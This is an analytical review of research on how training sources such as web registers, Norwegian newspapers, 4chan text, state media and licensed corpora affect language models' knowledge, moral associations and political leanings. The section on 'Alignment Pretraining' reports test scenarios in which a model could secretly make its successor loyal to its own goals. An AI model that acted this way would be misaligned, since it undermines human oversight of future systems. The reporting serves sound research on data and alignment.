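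The table shows how much text they had in each register and the average score of the model trained on it across nine tests, including the three above. They trained every model for 100 billion tokens, so they used the text in the smallest registers several times.

| Register | Tokens available (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description, such as reference sites | 695 | 43.7% |
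| Narrative, such as news and blogs | 545 | 44.1% |
| Informational persuasion, such as advertising | 421 | 39.3% |
| Opinion, such as reviews, opinion blogs and sermons | 416 | 44.7% |
| Interactive discussion, such as forums | 314 | 43.1% |
| Machine translation | 306 | 37.4% |
| How-to and instructions | 100 | 44.7% |
| Spoken, such as interviews and speeches | 32 | 42.2% |
| Lyrical, such as songs and poems | 20 | 35.8% |
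| News alone | 404 | 41.8% |
| A random sample of the whole corpus | – | 45.7% |

Discussion makes up about 11% of the web text in the nine main registers, less than news, and speech makes up about 1%. These shares are rough because the classifier can give a page several labels or none, but web text clearly isn't mostly conversation. A developer who trains on licensed text instead of the web loses a huge number of reviews, blogs and instructions, as well as discussion.

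The loss of opinion writing may matter more than the loss of forums. Opinion was among the best registers, although a quality filter like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 would probably score much of it below news. People who write reviews and opinion blogs say what they like and dislike and why, often about things no court or agency would consider.

The model trained only on news scored lower than the one trained on forums, and more than two points lower than the one trained on the broader narrative register, which includes both news and blogs. This is discouraging for a developer who hopes a newspaper archive will make up for the missing web text. But nobody would train a general model only on news, and a register that does badly alone can still be useful in a mixture.

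Different registers of training text helped with different tests. How-to text produced some of the best scores on HellaSwag and PIQA but some of the worst on MMLU, which fits the suspicion that HellaSwag mainly rewards training on practical instructions. Informational description was best for science and academic subjects. Narrative and opinion did well on SocialIQA, though the narrative model gained only about three points on that test during training. Stories could plausibly help a model predict how people react, but this result is weak evidence that they do.

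Myntti and colleagues then mixed registers in equal parts. A mixture of instructions and descriptions scored 46.6%, the same as FineWeb. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5%. Then adding narrative lowered it to 47.2%, and adding discussion lowered it to 46.4%. Finally, adding speech left it almost unchanged at 46.5%.

Because the amount of training was fixed, adding a register reduced the share of the others. Adding discussion, for example, cut opinion from a fifth of the mixture to a sixth. The lower score means only that forum text helped less with these nine tests than the text it replaced. Myntti and colleagues also trained only one model per mixture, so part of the 0.8-point drop may be due to chance.

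The tests could easily miss what a model learns from everyday speech. Myntti and colleagues recognise that none of their tests would reward a model for writing good poetry. The tests wouldn't reward good conversation either. Most of the questions concern science, school subjects, practical tasks or the meaning of pronouns. Only SocialIQA is mainly about how people treat each other, and its scores barely changed during training.

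One of the 57 subjects in MMLU is more relevant here because it tests injunctive norms. Models must judge whether somebody in a short scenario has done something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. Myntti and colleagues don't discuss that subject separately. Their models were small and averaged just under 30% on MMLU as a whole, where guessing would give 25%, so they probably couldn't have shown much difference on it anyway.

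A better test would cover things people discuss on forums and seldom explain elsewhere. For example, the model might read about someone who asks a neighbour to stop cooking fish, then estimate what share of people would find the request rude. Developers who choose their text by its effect on the usual tests, as Kandpal and colleagues did when they weighted Comma's training text, could cut conversation from a corpus without noticing any loss.

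### Newspapers and books in Norway

A Norwegian project found that newspapers improved its models. In late 2023, groups representing Norway's publishers complained about the use of their works in training, and the culture ministry asked the National Library to measure how much such works contribute. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting experiments.

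Researchers trained two models of 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on roughly 260 billion tokens. The base model's corpus left out books and newspapers whose copyright publishers control, except for some newspapers already available for language technology. The second model's corpus included the excluded books and newspapers. On 28 Norwegian tasks, grouped into nine skills, the second model scored 6.7% higher overall.

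To measure the effect of each type of text, researchers trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on one type at a time. Newspapers raised the overall score by 6.4% and nonfiction books raised it by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%.

| Text added to the base model | Norwegian language | Common-sense reasoning | Fairness and truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 39.9 | 53.5 |
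| Newspapers | 58.2 | 37.8 | 48.0 |
| Nonfiction books | 52.5 | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| Fiction books | 41.2 | 41.4 | 48.0 |

The newspapers' advantage came mostly from translation and from tests of the Norwegian language, such as correcting grammar and punctuating sentences. Professional editors do this kind of work every day, so it makes sense that text they have edited would help. Newspapers didn't help with common-sense reasoning. Fiction helped slightly, and books translated into Norwegian raised the common-sense score to 43.3 but lowered the overall score.

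The poor result for news that Myntti and colleagues report doesn't really conflict with the Norwegian one, although they contrast the two. They trained a model only on news, whereas de la Rosa and colleagues used newspapers to further train a model that had already been trained on a great deal of other text. The tests were also in different languages and measured different skills.

The fairness score comes closer to measuring values than anything else in the study. One part covers bias about race, religion, gender, age, occupation and similar characteristics, and the other covers truthfulness, using questions about common misconceptions. Newspapers and fiction each lowered the combined score by more than five points, while nonfiction raised it by three.

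The combined score doesn't show whether the newspaper model was more prejudiced or more often mistaken. The comparison with the base model is also unfair, because the other models had 10,000 extra training steps, and De la Rosa and colleagues report no model trained for those extra steps on the base corpus. The newspaper and nonfiction models can be compared without this problem, and their scores differed by more than eight points. Newspapers and nonfiction are both edited and professionally published, so a developer can't assume that all institutional text affects a model's fairness in the same way.

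About 70% of the words in the base corpus came from general web collections. The Norwegian study therefore measured the effect of adding publishers' text to a mostly web-based corpus. Developers of licensed models need to know how a model performs when trained without web text. De la Rosa and colleagues also repeated the main comparison using Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English text. Adding the publishers' text to that model's training improved the overall score by less than 1%, either because the model had already seen so much text or because its earlier training text included similar material.

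### Removing a source, and replacing the web with textbooks

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the standard earlier work on such questions. Nine of the models were each trained on the Pile without one group of sources. The researchers then trained these nine further, all in the same way, to answer questions and tested them on 27 question sets.

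Removing the Pile's general web pages reduced scores by 4.8% on average, removing books reduced them by 2.7%, and removing legal text reduced them by only 0.6%. The comparison is uneven because the web pages made up 27% of the corpus and the legal text 9%. Still, it suggests that losing court opinions harms a model less than losing web pages, at least at answering general questions.

The results for common-sense questions look even more relevant. Scores fell by 3.5% without the social sources, which made up only about 1% of the corpus, and by 2.6% without the legal text. But removing biomedical papers or computer code lowered the same scores by nearly 6%, and there is no obvious reason why either should matter so much to common sense, so the estimates are probably too noisy to compare sources this closely. Myntti and colleagues' later study avoids some of this difficulty by giving every register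 the same amount of training.

Longpre and colleagues also tested the effect of the text's age. They trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on tasks with known dates, such as classifying news articles and tweets. Models did best when their pretraining text was from about the same time as the test. They lost about 0.4 points on average for each year of mismatch, and further training on examples from the same year as the test didn't fully make up for this. The loss is small, but the texts were less than ten years apart. Much of the fiction in licensed corpora is about a century old, and post-training may not automatically bring its picture of family life up to date.

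Later in 2023, Microsoft researchers trained a model, phi-1.5, mostly on textbook-style text instead of web pages. Another language model had written most of the corpus, which was about 30 billion tokens. Phi-1.5 had 1.3 billion parameters, but it did about as well on common-sense tests as models five times its size. This is good evidence that tidy, explanatory prose can contain the knowledge those tests measure.

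The phi-1.5 result is much weaker evidence that a developer can do without informal human writing, because the model that generated the textbooks had learned from a large amount of human text. Phi-1.5 could therefore pick up everyday knowledge second-hand. Generated text has since become common in training corpora, but Kandpal and colleagues excluded from the Common Pile any text generated by models trained on unlicensed text. Nobody has settled whether a developer can put an open licence on such a model's output.

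### Why some toxic text may be useful

Longpre and colleagues also varied how much toxic text they removed. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced less abuse but were worse at recognising it. The strictest filter removed 39% of the corpus and reduced scores on ordinary questions by 2.7%, though part of that loss may come from training on less text.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on toxic text might make a model easier to control. They trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered web corpus, and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The researchers measured how toxic the models' writing was before and after trying to reduce the toxicity.

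Their main correction method was steering. A model represents each passage as a long list of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in those numbers that separates toxic passages from harmless ones. While the model writes, they push the numbers away from the toxic side. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups and disabled people.

| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
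|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Before steering, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the one that hadn't. But even weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the other model. Weak steering also barely reduced its ability to predict ordinary text, while strong steering did noticeably more harm. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up around 10% of the training text, and it shrank when Li and colleagues added more.

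Their explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for in its internal numbers. A concept that seldom appears in the training text may share its direction with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it disturbs them too. With more examples, the model can represent the concept in a direction of its own. Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a tiny artificial model. In the real language models, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the internal numbers slightly more accurately after the models had trained on 4chan.

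The benefit also appeared after post-training with examples of better and worse answers. The model whose training data was 10% 4chan scored 27.5 on the same prompts, compared with 38.9 for the model trained only on C4.

These results are a reason to hesitate before removing every rude passage from a licensed corpus. A model trained only on courteous text might write politely by default but have a poor grasp of what makes a remark insulting. A model might also misunderstand other things that institutional text rarely contains, such as mild disapproval between friends, which it could confuse with official condemnation. But Li and colleagues tested only toxicity, and 4chan does not represent everyday speech. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with ordinary conversation to learn whether the effect extends beyond toxicity.

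### Stories about AI and the choices a model makes

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured which actions a model chooses, whereas most of these experiments measure what a model knows or how it writes. The researchers wanted to know whether models behave worse because their training text contains so many stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or seize power.

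Researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For another, they replaced most discussion of AI with other text from the corpus. They trained the remaining two on the unfiltered text plus about 1% specially generated documents, such as news articles and science fiction passages. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

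The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make that successor loyal to the current model's goals. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. The model that had read about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Stories about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%.

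Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of documents for each of these questions, so the models had read about very similar situations. They therefore also tested the models on 1,503 questions for which they had generated no documents. On these, the good examples still reduced the rate of bad choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples made no difference. Judging by these multiple-choice results, the models seem to have learned something general from the good examples.

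The results from Tice and colleagues are strong evidence that pretraining text can change a model's own conduct, but they aren't evidence about human norms, because the experiment varied only text about AI. A corpus of patents, company filings and old novels probably contains fewer stories about scheming machines than the web does, so a model trained on it might behave more like the model trained on filtered text, though the experiment didn't test this.

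The experiment also shows that a small share of text can have a large effect if it concentrates on the behaviour in question. Transcribed speech makes up about 0.5% of Comma's training mixture, not far below the 1% that Tice and colleagues added. But it covers many subjects, and probably only a tiny part of it concerns any one norm, such as whether it's all right to pay a builder in cash.

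## Values measured in models trained on different sources

A few researchers have trained models on text from different sources and then measured what the models associate with right and wrong, or with political ideas. The main studies compare newswires with scripture, a censored encyclopaedia with an uncensored one, and Fox News with CNN, but none compares licensed institutional text with the open web. The sources they compare differ in several ways, so a difference between the models might come from institutional authorship, or from censorship or the text's age, topic or language.

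### How to score a "should I" question

The nearest precedent is *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020), which predates ChatGPT. It used a sentence encoder, a program that converts a sentence into a list of 512 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An encoder can't reply in words, so the researchers inferred its answers from the numbers. They did this for the action "kill people" as follows.

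1. Encode the question "Should I kill people?"
2. Encode two opposite answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not".
3. Compare the question with each answer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated.
4. Subtract the similarity to "no" from the similarity to "yes".
5. Repeat with nine other questions, such as "Is it okay to…?", "Is it allowed to…?" and "Is it polite to…?", and average the ten results.

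In symbols, the score for each question is

cos(question, yes) − cos(question, no).

A higher score means more approval. The original encoder was trained on forums, question-and-answer sites, news and Wikipedia. It scored "kill time" at 0.009 and "kill people" at −0.047, so its scores depended partly on context.

Schramowski and colleagues checked the method on 100 verbs, half with very pleasant associations and half with very unpleasant ones, according to a separate model of word meanings. The method's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with these associations. This shows that the scores aren't random, but it also suggests that they partly measure how pleasant a phrase sounds. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but the score rose to 0.019 when the researchers described the people with seven flattering adjectives, including "lovely" and "funny". The encoder also rated eating animal products as worse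 than killing people.

Averaging the ten questions hides the difference between "Is it allowed to…?", which is about rules, and "Is it polite to…?", which is about manners. This difference matters for institutional text because training on statutes might change a model's answer to the first question but not the second, and the average would then show only a slight change.

### Newswires, old books and scripture

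Schramowski and colleagues then continued training the encoder on seven collections of text, one at a time, mainly by having it predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. After each run, they rescored and ranked about 125 actions. The table shows some of the ranks, where 1 is the most approved.

| Action | Reuters 1996–97 | Reuters 2008–09 | Scripture and constitutions | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 |
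|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a good parent | 1 | 9 | 31 | 26 | 75 | 3 |
| Go to church | 19 | 27 | 11 | 110 | 73 | 57 |
| Love my parents | 83 | 70 | 35 | 18 | 13 | 44 |
| Divorce my wife | 115 | 125 | 96 | 47 | 28 | 123 |
| Kill time | 76 | 1 | 16 | 63 | 79 | 24 |
| Kill people | 123 | 84 | 67 | 75 | 98 | 122 |
| Be moral | 68 | 53 | 121 | 19 | 32 | 113 |

Some of these results seem to reflect changes in society. Schramowski and colleagues point out that parenthood and marriage ranked lower in the news of 2008–09 than in earlier news, while going to work and going to school rose to second and third place. Going to church ranked highest in the collection that included scripture, and loving one's parents ranked higher in books and scripture than in most of the news.

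Other results make that reading hard to accept. The method ranked "torture myself" second in the books from 1510 to 1699. "Kill time" rose from 76th place to first between the same two news collections, although people's opinion of idleness surely didn't change that much in twelve years. If the method can produce a jump of 75 places for no apparent reason, a fall of eight places for parenthood means very little.

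The third news collection, from 1987, had only about 107,000 sentences, compared with roughly 12 million in each of the other two. It didn't contain the word "divorce", yet the encoder trained on it ranked "divorce my wife" near the bottom. That ranking presumably came from the forums, news and encyclopaedia articles in the encoder's earlier training, or from the words around "divorce".

The collection of scripture and constitutions would be the most relevant one here if its results were easier to interpret. It combined four religious books with the constitutions of 193 countries, about 168,000 sentences in total. Constitutions are clearly institutional text, but scripture is far older and was written for a different purpose. Schramowski and colleagues report only pooled results, so the high rank of churchgoing may come entirely from the religious books. In the pooled results, "be moral"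 also ranked just above "be an evil person", and travelling to Germany ranked second, though "travel" and "Germany" never appear close together in the text.

The other comparisons don't isolate the effect of institutional authorship either. All the news came from Reuters, so any real difference between years would come from the period, the mix of topics or the amount of text. The books differ in age, but old spellings and scanning errors probably affected the results too. The study is good evidence that further training on different text changes a model's moral associations, but it can't show how they would change if the text came from courts and agencies.

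A related paper, *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), studied BERT, an early language model from Google that fills in missing words. According to *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), a survey of research on language and morality, later work mapped the moral bias of models such as BERT and tried to reduce it. Schramowski and colleagues had suggested a more informative experiment in which researchers would add text to a corpus or remove it and see how the moral scores change. Researchers studying censorship have since come closest to doing this.

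### Two Chinese encyclopaedias

The Chinese-language Wikipedia and Baidu Baike make a better comparison than newswires and scripture because both are user-written online encyclopaedias in Chinese. The Chinese government has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015. Baidu Baike is available in China, but it reviews every edit before publication and makes contributors register their real names. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, it accepts only government outlets as sources. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) report that they got an error message when they tried to create a page about the June Fourth Movement, the protests of 1989.

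They used word representations that other researchers had learned from each encyclopaedia with word2vec, the same tool that linked women with homemaking after training on Google News. They measured whether words about an idea such as democracy were closer to favourable or unfavourable terms. One list of these terms came from Chinese propaganda and contrasted stability and prosperity with chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of Chinese words of praise and criticism. For comparison, they did the same with articles from 1947 to 2016 in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

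The table shows how each source differed from Wikipedia. A negative number means the source was less favourable. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Idea | Baidu Baike, stability or chaos | Baidu Baike, good or bad | *People's Daily*, stability or chaos | *People's Daily*, good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.40 | −0.97 |
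| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 | −0.29 | −0.51 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Dissidents | −0.91 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

Users write Baidu Baike's articles, but its associations mostly resemble those of the *People's Daily*. An institution that decides what other people may publish can therefore make their text resemble its own, at least on politics. Institutional authorship may still have a separate effect, because the newspaper's associations with elections were much less favourable than Baidu Baike's on the general list. But the newspaper's archive goes back to 1947, so the age of its text could also explain that difference.

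The two lists can produce different results. Protest was closer to chaos in both Chinese sources than in Wikipedia, but hardly more negative in general. A model trained on such text might describe a demonstration as disorderly without condemning it.

Yang and Roberts expected a model trained on Baidu Baike to have negative associations with the 18 dissidents, but the results were inconsistent. They think Baidu Baike contained too little about these people to create strong associations. Two-thirds of the dissidents had more pages linking to them in Wikipedia than in Baidu Baike, which was sixteen times larger. If an institution leaves someone out of its text, a model trained on that text may learn no hostility towards them, and a test for hostility would not detect the omission.

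Yang and Roberts also tested whether these associations affect a practical task. They trained programs to label Chinese news headlines as positive or negative, using the same hand-labelled examples but word representations learned from different sources. They tested the programs on more than 12,000 headlines containing the words they studied. The best type of program was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's representations and 81.6% with Wikipedia's.

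Overall accuracy was almost the same, so a developer who checked only that would have missed differences in the errors. With Baidu Baike's representations, the programs rated headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively, and headlines about figures the party admires more positively. For example, a headline saying that the Taiwanese leader Tsai Ing-wen hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy had a positive human label, but one program labelled it negative. For freedom, democracy and protest, the differences were at least twice as large with the simplest program as with the best one, so a more capable model may depend less on these associations. But for the admired figures, the difference was the same size with both programs.

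Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopaedias. Many of Wikipedia's Chinese contributors live in Taiwan, Hong Kong or elsewhere outside mainland China, and might describe elections differently even without censorship. Censorship also influences who is willing to contribute. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of who writes, what they dare to write and what reviewers reject. Differences in language and topic matter less, because both encyclopaedias are in Chinese and cover nearly everything.

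Their study used static word representations, which give each word the same set of numbers in every sentence. Current models represent a word differently depending on its context, so they might learn that the *People's Daily* and a Taiwanese newspaper describe elections differently. Until recently, it was unclear whether such models still absorb a government's view.

### State media in training data

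Yang and Roberts helped to answer it in a larger study, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web pages, for text that matched either news that Chinese officials had scripted for newspapers to print or content from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app.

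Waight and colleagues found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of those in the dataset. That was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The rate reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. A small share of a corpus can therefore supply much of what a model reads about a particular subject.

Many of these documents may not have come from official websites. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says that official phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it seems to be part of the general conversation. This complicates any comparison between institutional text and the web, because a blog post may repeat words that a ministry wrote.

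Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by continuing to pretrain Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Chinese documents. They asked the original and retrained models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. After training on 6,400 documents of state-coordinated media, the retrained model gave the more favourable of the two answers nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had made no difference. The effect also appeared in other languages, especially those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese.

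Waight and colleagues compared three kinds of Chinese text and found that scripted news had the largest effect, other state media had a smaller one, and general web text had the smallest. This is the best evidence so far that institutional authorship matters in itself. All three were in Chinese, so language can't explain the ranking, and much of the general web text had presumably been subject to the same censorship.

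Differences in topic may explain part of this, however. State news is largely about leaders and institutions, whereas general web text also covers shopping, health and many other subjects. Training a model on 6,400 articles about leaders would probably change its answers about leaders more than training it on general web text, whoever wrote the articles. A better comparison would use independent reporting on the same leaders and events, but mainland China has little of it. This objection applies less to the difference between scripted news and other state media, since both are official news.

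The "nearly 80%" figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more, so the difference could be a great deal of extra praise or a slightly warmer tone. Llama 2 was also trained on these documents last, with no other text mixed in. In ordinary pretraining they would be a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

Commercial models show a similar pattern, though the evidence about its cause is weaker. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. They found no meaningful difference on subjects unrelated to China. The same study also covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. For countries with less press freedom, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English.

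Solomon Messing, another of the researchers, later repeated the tests on current models. Answers were more pro-government for countries with less press freedom, with a very strong correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries. Every model he tested was still more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Newer models also completed distinctive phrases from state media much more often than older ones.

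Training text could explain the correlation across countries, but countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many other ways, including how much text exists in their languages. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that the researchers suspect the cause is ordinary training rather than deliberate manipulation, and are unsure whether future systems will be more sensitive to state media.

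In models from Chinese companies, regulation could have the same effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both languages. But China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive answers, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes these restrictions from bias inherited from training text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects its choice of text, the languages it supports and its moderation policies. An outsider who sees only the answers can't easily tell which of these was responsible. The Llama experiment avoids this problem because the researchers changed the training text themselves.

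### What state media implies for licensed text

State media is institutional and edited, and governments often want it to circulate widely, so it may be easier to use legally than an independent newspaper that depends on subscriptions. In English, this hardly matters for the Common Pile, because openly licensed news is a tiny part of it. It could matter much more in a language with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data available in Uyghur.

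State institutions also disagree with each other. The same work found that Russian and Ukrainian state media took opposite positions on Crimea. A corpus containing both would record the dispute, while a corpus containing only one would present that government's position as normal. The effect of institutional text on a model's values therefore depends on which institutions the developer includes and whether they are free to disagree. Court opinions with published dissents should affect a model quite differently from scripted news.

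Some developers already correct for censorship. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, explains that its developers filter Russian-language web text with particular care because Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as gay rights. The one-sidedness of Russian web pages on those subjects therefore doesn't reflect "organic societal consensus", and the developers are right that a count of such pages is poor evidence of what Russians think. Filtering removes the state's view but can't restore what people would have written if they had been free to, and heavy filtering may leave very little text on the subject.

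### Models adapted to a news diet

News outlets and their audiences differ even without censorship. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model adapted to one outlet's news could predict how that outlet's audience would answer a survey.

The researchers started with BERT, which had been trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They then trained separate copies on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, *The New York Times* or National Public Radio, using an average of 384 online articles for each. They turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word, such as one stating that closing most businesses was "[BLANK]" to deal with the outbreak. Each copy estimated the probability of "necessary" and "unnecessary", including their synonyms, and the researchers divided these estimates by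 the original BERT's. A high score meant that training on the news had made that answer more likely.

They compared these scores with four national surveys by the Pew Research Center from March to June 2020, which had asked people for their main source of news. The correlation between a model's score for an answer and the share of the outlet's audience that chose it was 0.46. The original BERT, which had seen no news about the pandemic, managed 0.27, and a much simpler word-counting model trained on the same news managed 0.24. (The synonyms mattered a lot. Without them, the adapted models' correlation fell to 0.19.)

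A correlation of 0.46 is impressive for a few hundred articles and a small model, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Predictions were more accurate for groups in which more people followed coronavirus news very closely. News text may therefore be a poor guide to the opinions of people who rarely read it.

The second part of the study is more relevant to everyday norms. Chu and colleagues adapted models to economic news and compared them with two years of monthly consumer confidence surveys. The overall correlation was only 0.10, but it varied greatly between questions.

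| Type of question | Correlation with survey answers |
|---|---|
| How the country has been doing | 0.38 |
| How the country will do | 0.26 |
| How the respondent will do | 0.13 |

The correlation was negative for questions about how respondents' own finances had changed. This makes sense, because people don't need to read a newspaper to know whether they are better off. They use the news to learn about things they can't observe themselves, such as business conditions across the country.

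The same limit probably applies to norms. A newspaper archive might help a model predict what readers think of a new tax on cash payments, but be much less help in predicting whether they would pay their own builder in cash. Chu and colleagues also suggest that news has more influence when people don't yet have firm opinions on a subject. The coronavirus was new in early 2020, but most people learn what they owe a neighbour or a sister long before they start reading newspapers.

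All four outlets in the coronavirus study were professional news organisations writing in English about the same subject in the same weeks. Topic, period and language therefore explain little of the difference between the adapted models, and censorship explains none of it. For instance, the Fox model predicted that a larger share of people would call the virus a minor threat than the CNN model did. When the researchers searched each outlet's coverage for sentences similar to that view, more of Fox's agreed with it. The choice of publisher can therefore change the opinions a model predicts, even among established news organisations with editors.

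GPT-NL's deal with the Dutch newspapers probably covers a wider range of readers than a contract with a single publisher would. But if the model can't identify which paper an article came from, it may learn a blend of the papers' outlooks that doesn't match any particular readership. Keeping the paper's name with each article would help the model learn which views go together.

Chu and colleagues stress that their study doesn't show that news formed anyone's opinions, because people often choose outlets they already agree with. This hardly matters for predicting opinion, since the text can be informative whether or not it shaped people's views. For licensed corpora, the missing comparison is with informal text. The researchers didn't adapt BERT to forum posts, so the study can't show whether newspapers or their readers' own comments would predict the surveys better.

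BERT is also tiny by current standards. In much of the work since, researchers have told a large model to answer as a member of some group would, such as a retired Texan. That tests what the model has already learned about the group, but it can't show which sources the knowledge came from, because the training text stays the same.

### Tracing a moral explanation to its text

Another approach is to look for the origin of a finished model's moral judgements in its training data. This is possible with OLMo 2, whose developers published its training text. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the 32-billion-parameter version thousands of moral dilemmas and asked it to reason step by step before deciding whether an action was permissible. They then used the tool OLMoTrace to find word sequences in the answers that also appear in the training text.

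Across more than 26,000 English answers, over 90% of the matching documents came from a large collection of web pages. Most of the rest came from research papers, Wikipedia and post-training examples. The pages that matched most often included a textbook chapter on ethics in management, a debate about utilitarianism (the view that the best action is the one with the best overall consequences), and a Christian pastor's blog.

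Web pages made up 67% to 75% of the top-ranked matches, depending on the set of dilemmas, but pages from the same collection make up about 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining text. If every kind of text were equally useful for moral reasoning, the web would supply about 95% of the matches. Other sources, including academic ones, supplied a larger share of the closest matches than of the pretraining text. The web's majority among the matches therefore doesn't show that models learn their morals from the web, or that licensed text would leave them without any.

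Only about 3.1% of the words in the model's English answers were part of a matching sequence. Of the matched words, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and about 1% in the decision itself. Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same amount of matching text. Some matches repeated the question, and others were stock phrases or technical terms from moral philosophy, which were most common when the task was about a philosophical theory.

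Suppose the model advises someone not to pay a builder in cash because "it would be unfair to other taxpayers", and the tool finds those words in a tax agency's leaflet. The model may have copied the phrase from the leaflet but learned the judgement from thousands of forum posts that express it differently, or learned to disapprove of cheating from stories that never mention tax. The tool would miss both sources because it finds only identical wording. The phrase may also appear on hundreds of other pages, and the model could have learned it from any of them.

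Farid and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgement. They conclude that the model combines what it has learned from many kinds of text instead of reproducing particular moral verdicts. The small amount of matching text is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't show which kinds of text the model needed.

They also compared answers in six languages, which helps to separate language from values. The 13 models they tested often reached different verdicts on the same dilemma in different languages. When OLMo 2 answered in another language, most of the matching pages with web addresses were in that language too. But the models' decisions were only weakly and inconsistently related to the moral values that speakers of each language reported. Adding Hindi court judgments and newspapers to a corpus might therefore improve a model's Hindi without making its moral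 decisions much more like those of Hindi speakers.

To find out whether the tax agency's leaflet had influenced the advice about builders, researchers would have to remove the leaflet from the training data and retrain the model. Even then, the advice might not change, because other pages make the same argument. Researchers would probably need to remove all official writing about cash payments in one run and all informal writing about them in another, then see which removal changed the advice more.

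## Released models trained on licensed or public-domain text

Some developers have released models trained without most of the web, and researchers can question these models directly. Their answers can't isolate the effect of the training text, because the models also differ in many other ways.

### Comma, KL3M, Pleias and GPT-NL

Comma is in the middle grade of restriction. *Comma v0.1-2T*, Common Pile's page for the second version, states that the model may reflect social biases in its training text despite the toxicity filtering. It is a base model with no alignment training, so it has no guardrails. The page lists 11 test scores, for subjects such as science, programming and common sense. SocialIQA is the closest to a test of norms, but none of the tests measures what the model's output endorses or how well the model handles slang.

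Soon after Comma's release, the programmer Simon Willison prompted it with "Facts about pelicans:" (Willison, 2025, *Comma v0.1 1T and 2T*). It produced a numbered list in which pelicans were very good swimmers, flyers, hunters and eaters, then "very good parents" and "very good friends". The model was repeating a pattern, as base models often do, so the list is poor evidence of its values. A list of facts about women that ended with "very good mothers" would be equally poor evidence.

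Willison found a base model much harder to evaluate than a chatbot. A researcher can still evaluate one by comparing the probabilities it gives to approving and disapproving words, as Chu and colleagues did with BERT. This takes many prompts in different wordings, while a casual trial usually uses only one prompt.

KL3M is the strictest case. The company 273 Ventures released the first KL3M models in 2024, with 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Models that small often can't answer open questions coherently, so a strange answer to a question about a noisy neighbour might show only that the model is weak.

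The KL3M project has post-training material drawn from official documents, which most licensed models lack. Bommarito and colleagues list questions and answers from federal agencies' web pages, and conversations from congressional hearings and rulemaking. An assistant trained on these wouldn't need to learn how to behave in conversation from another chatbot, but its examples of conversation would come largely from witnesses answering a committee.

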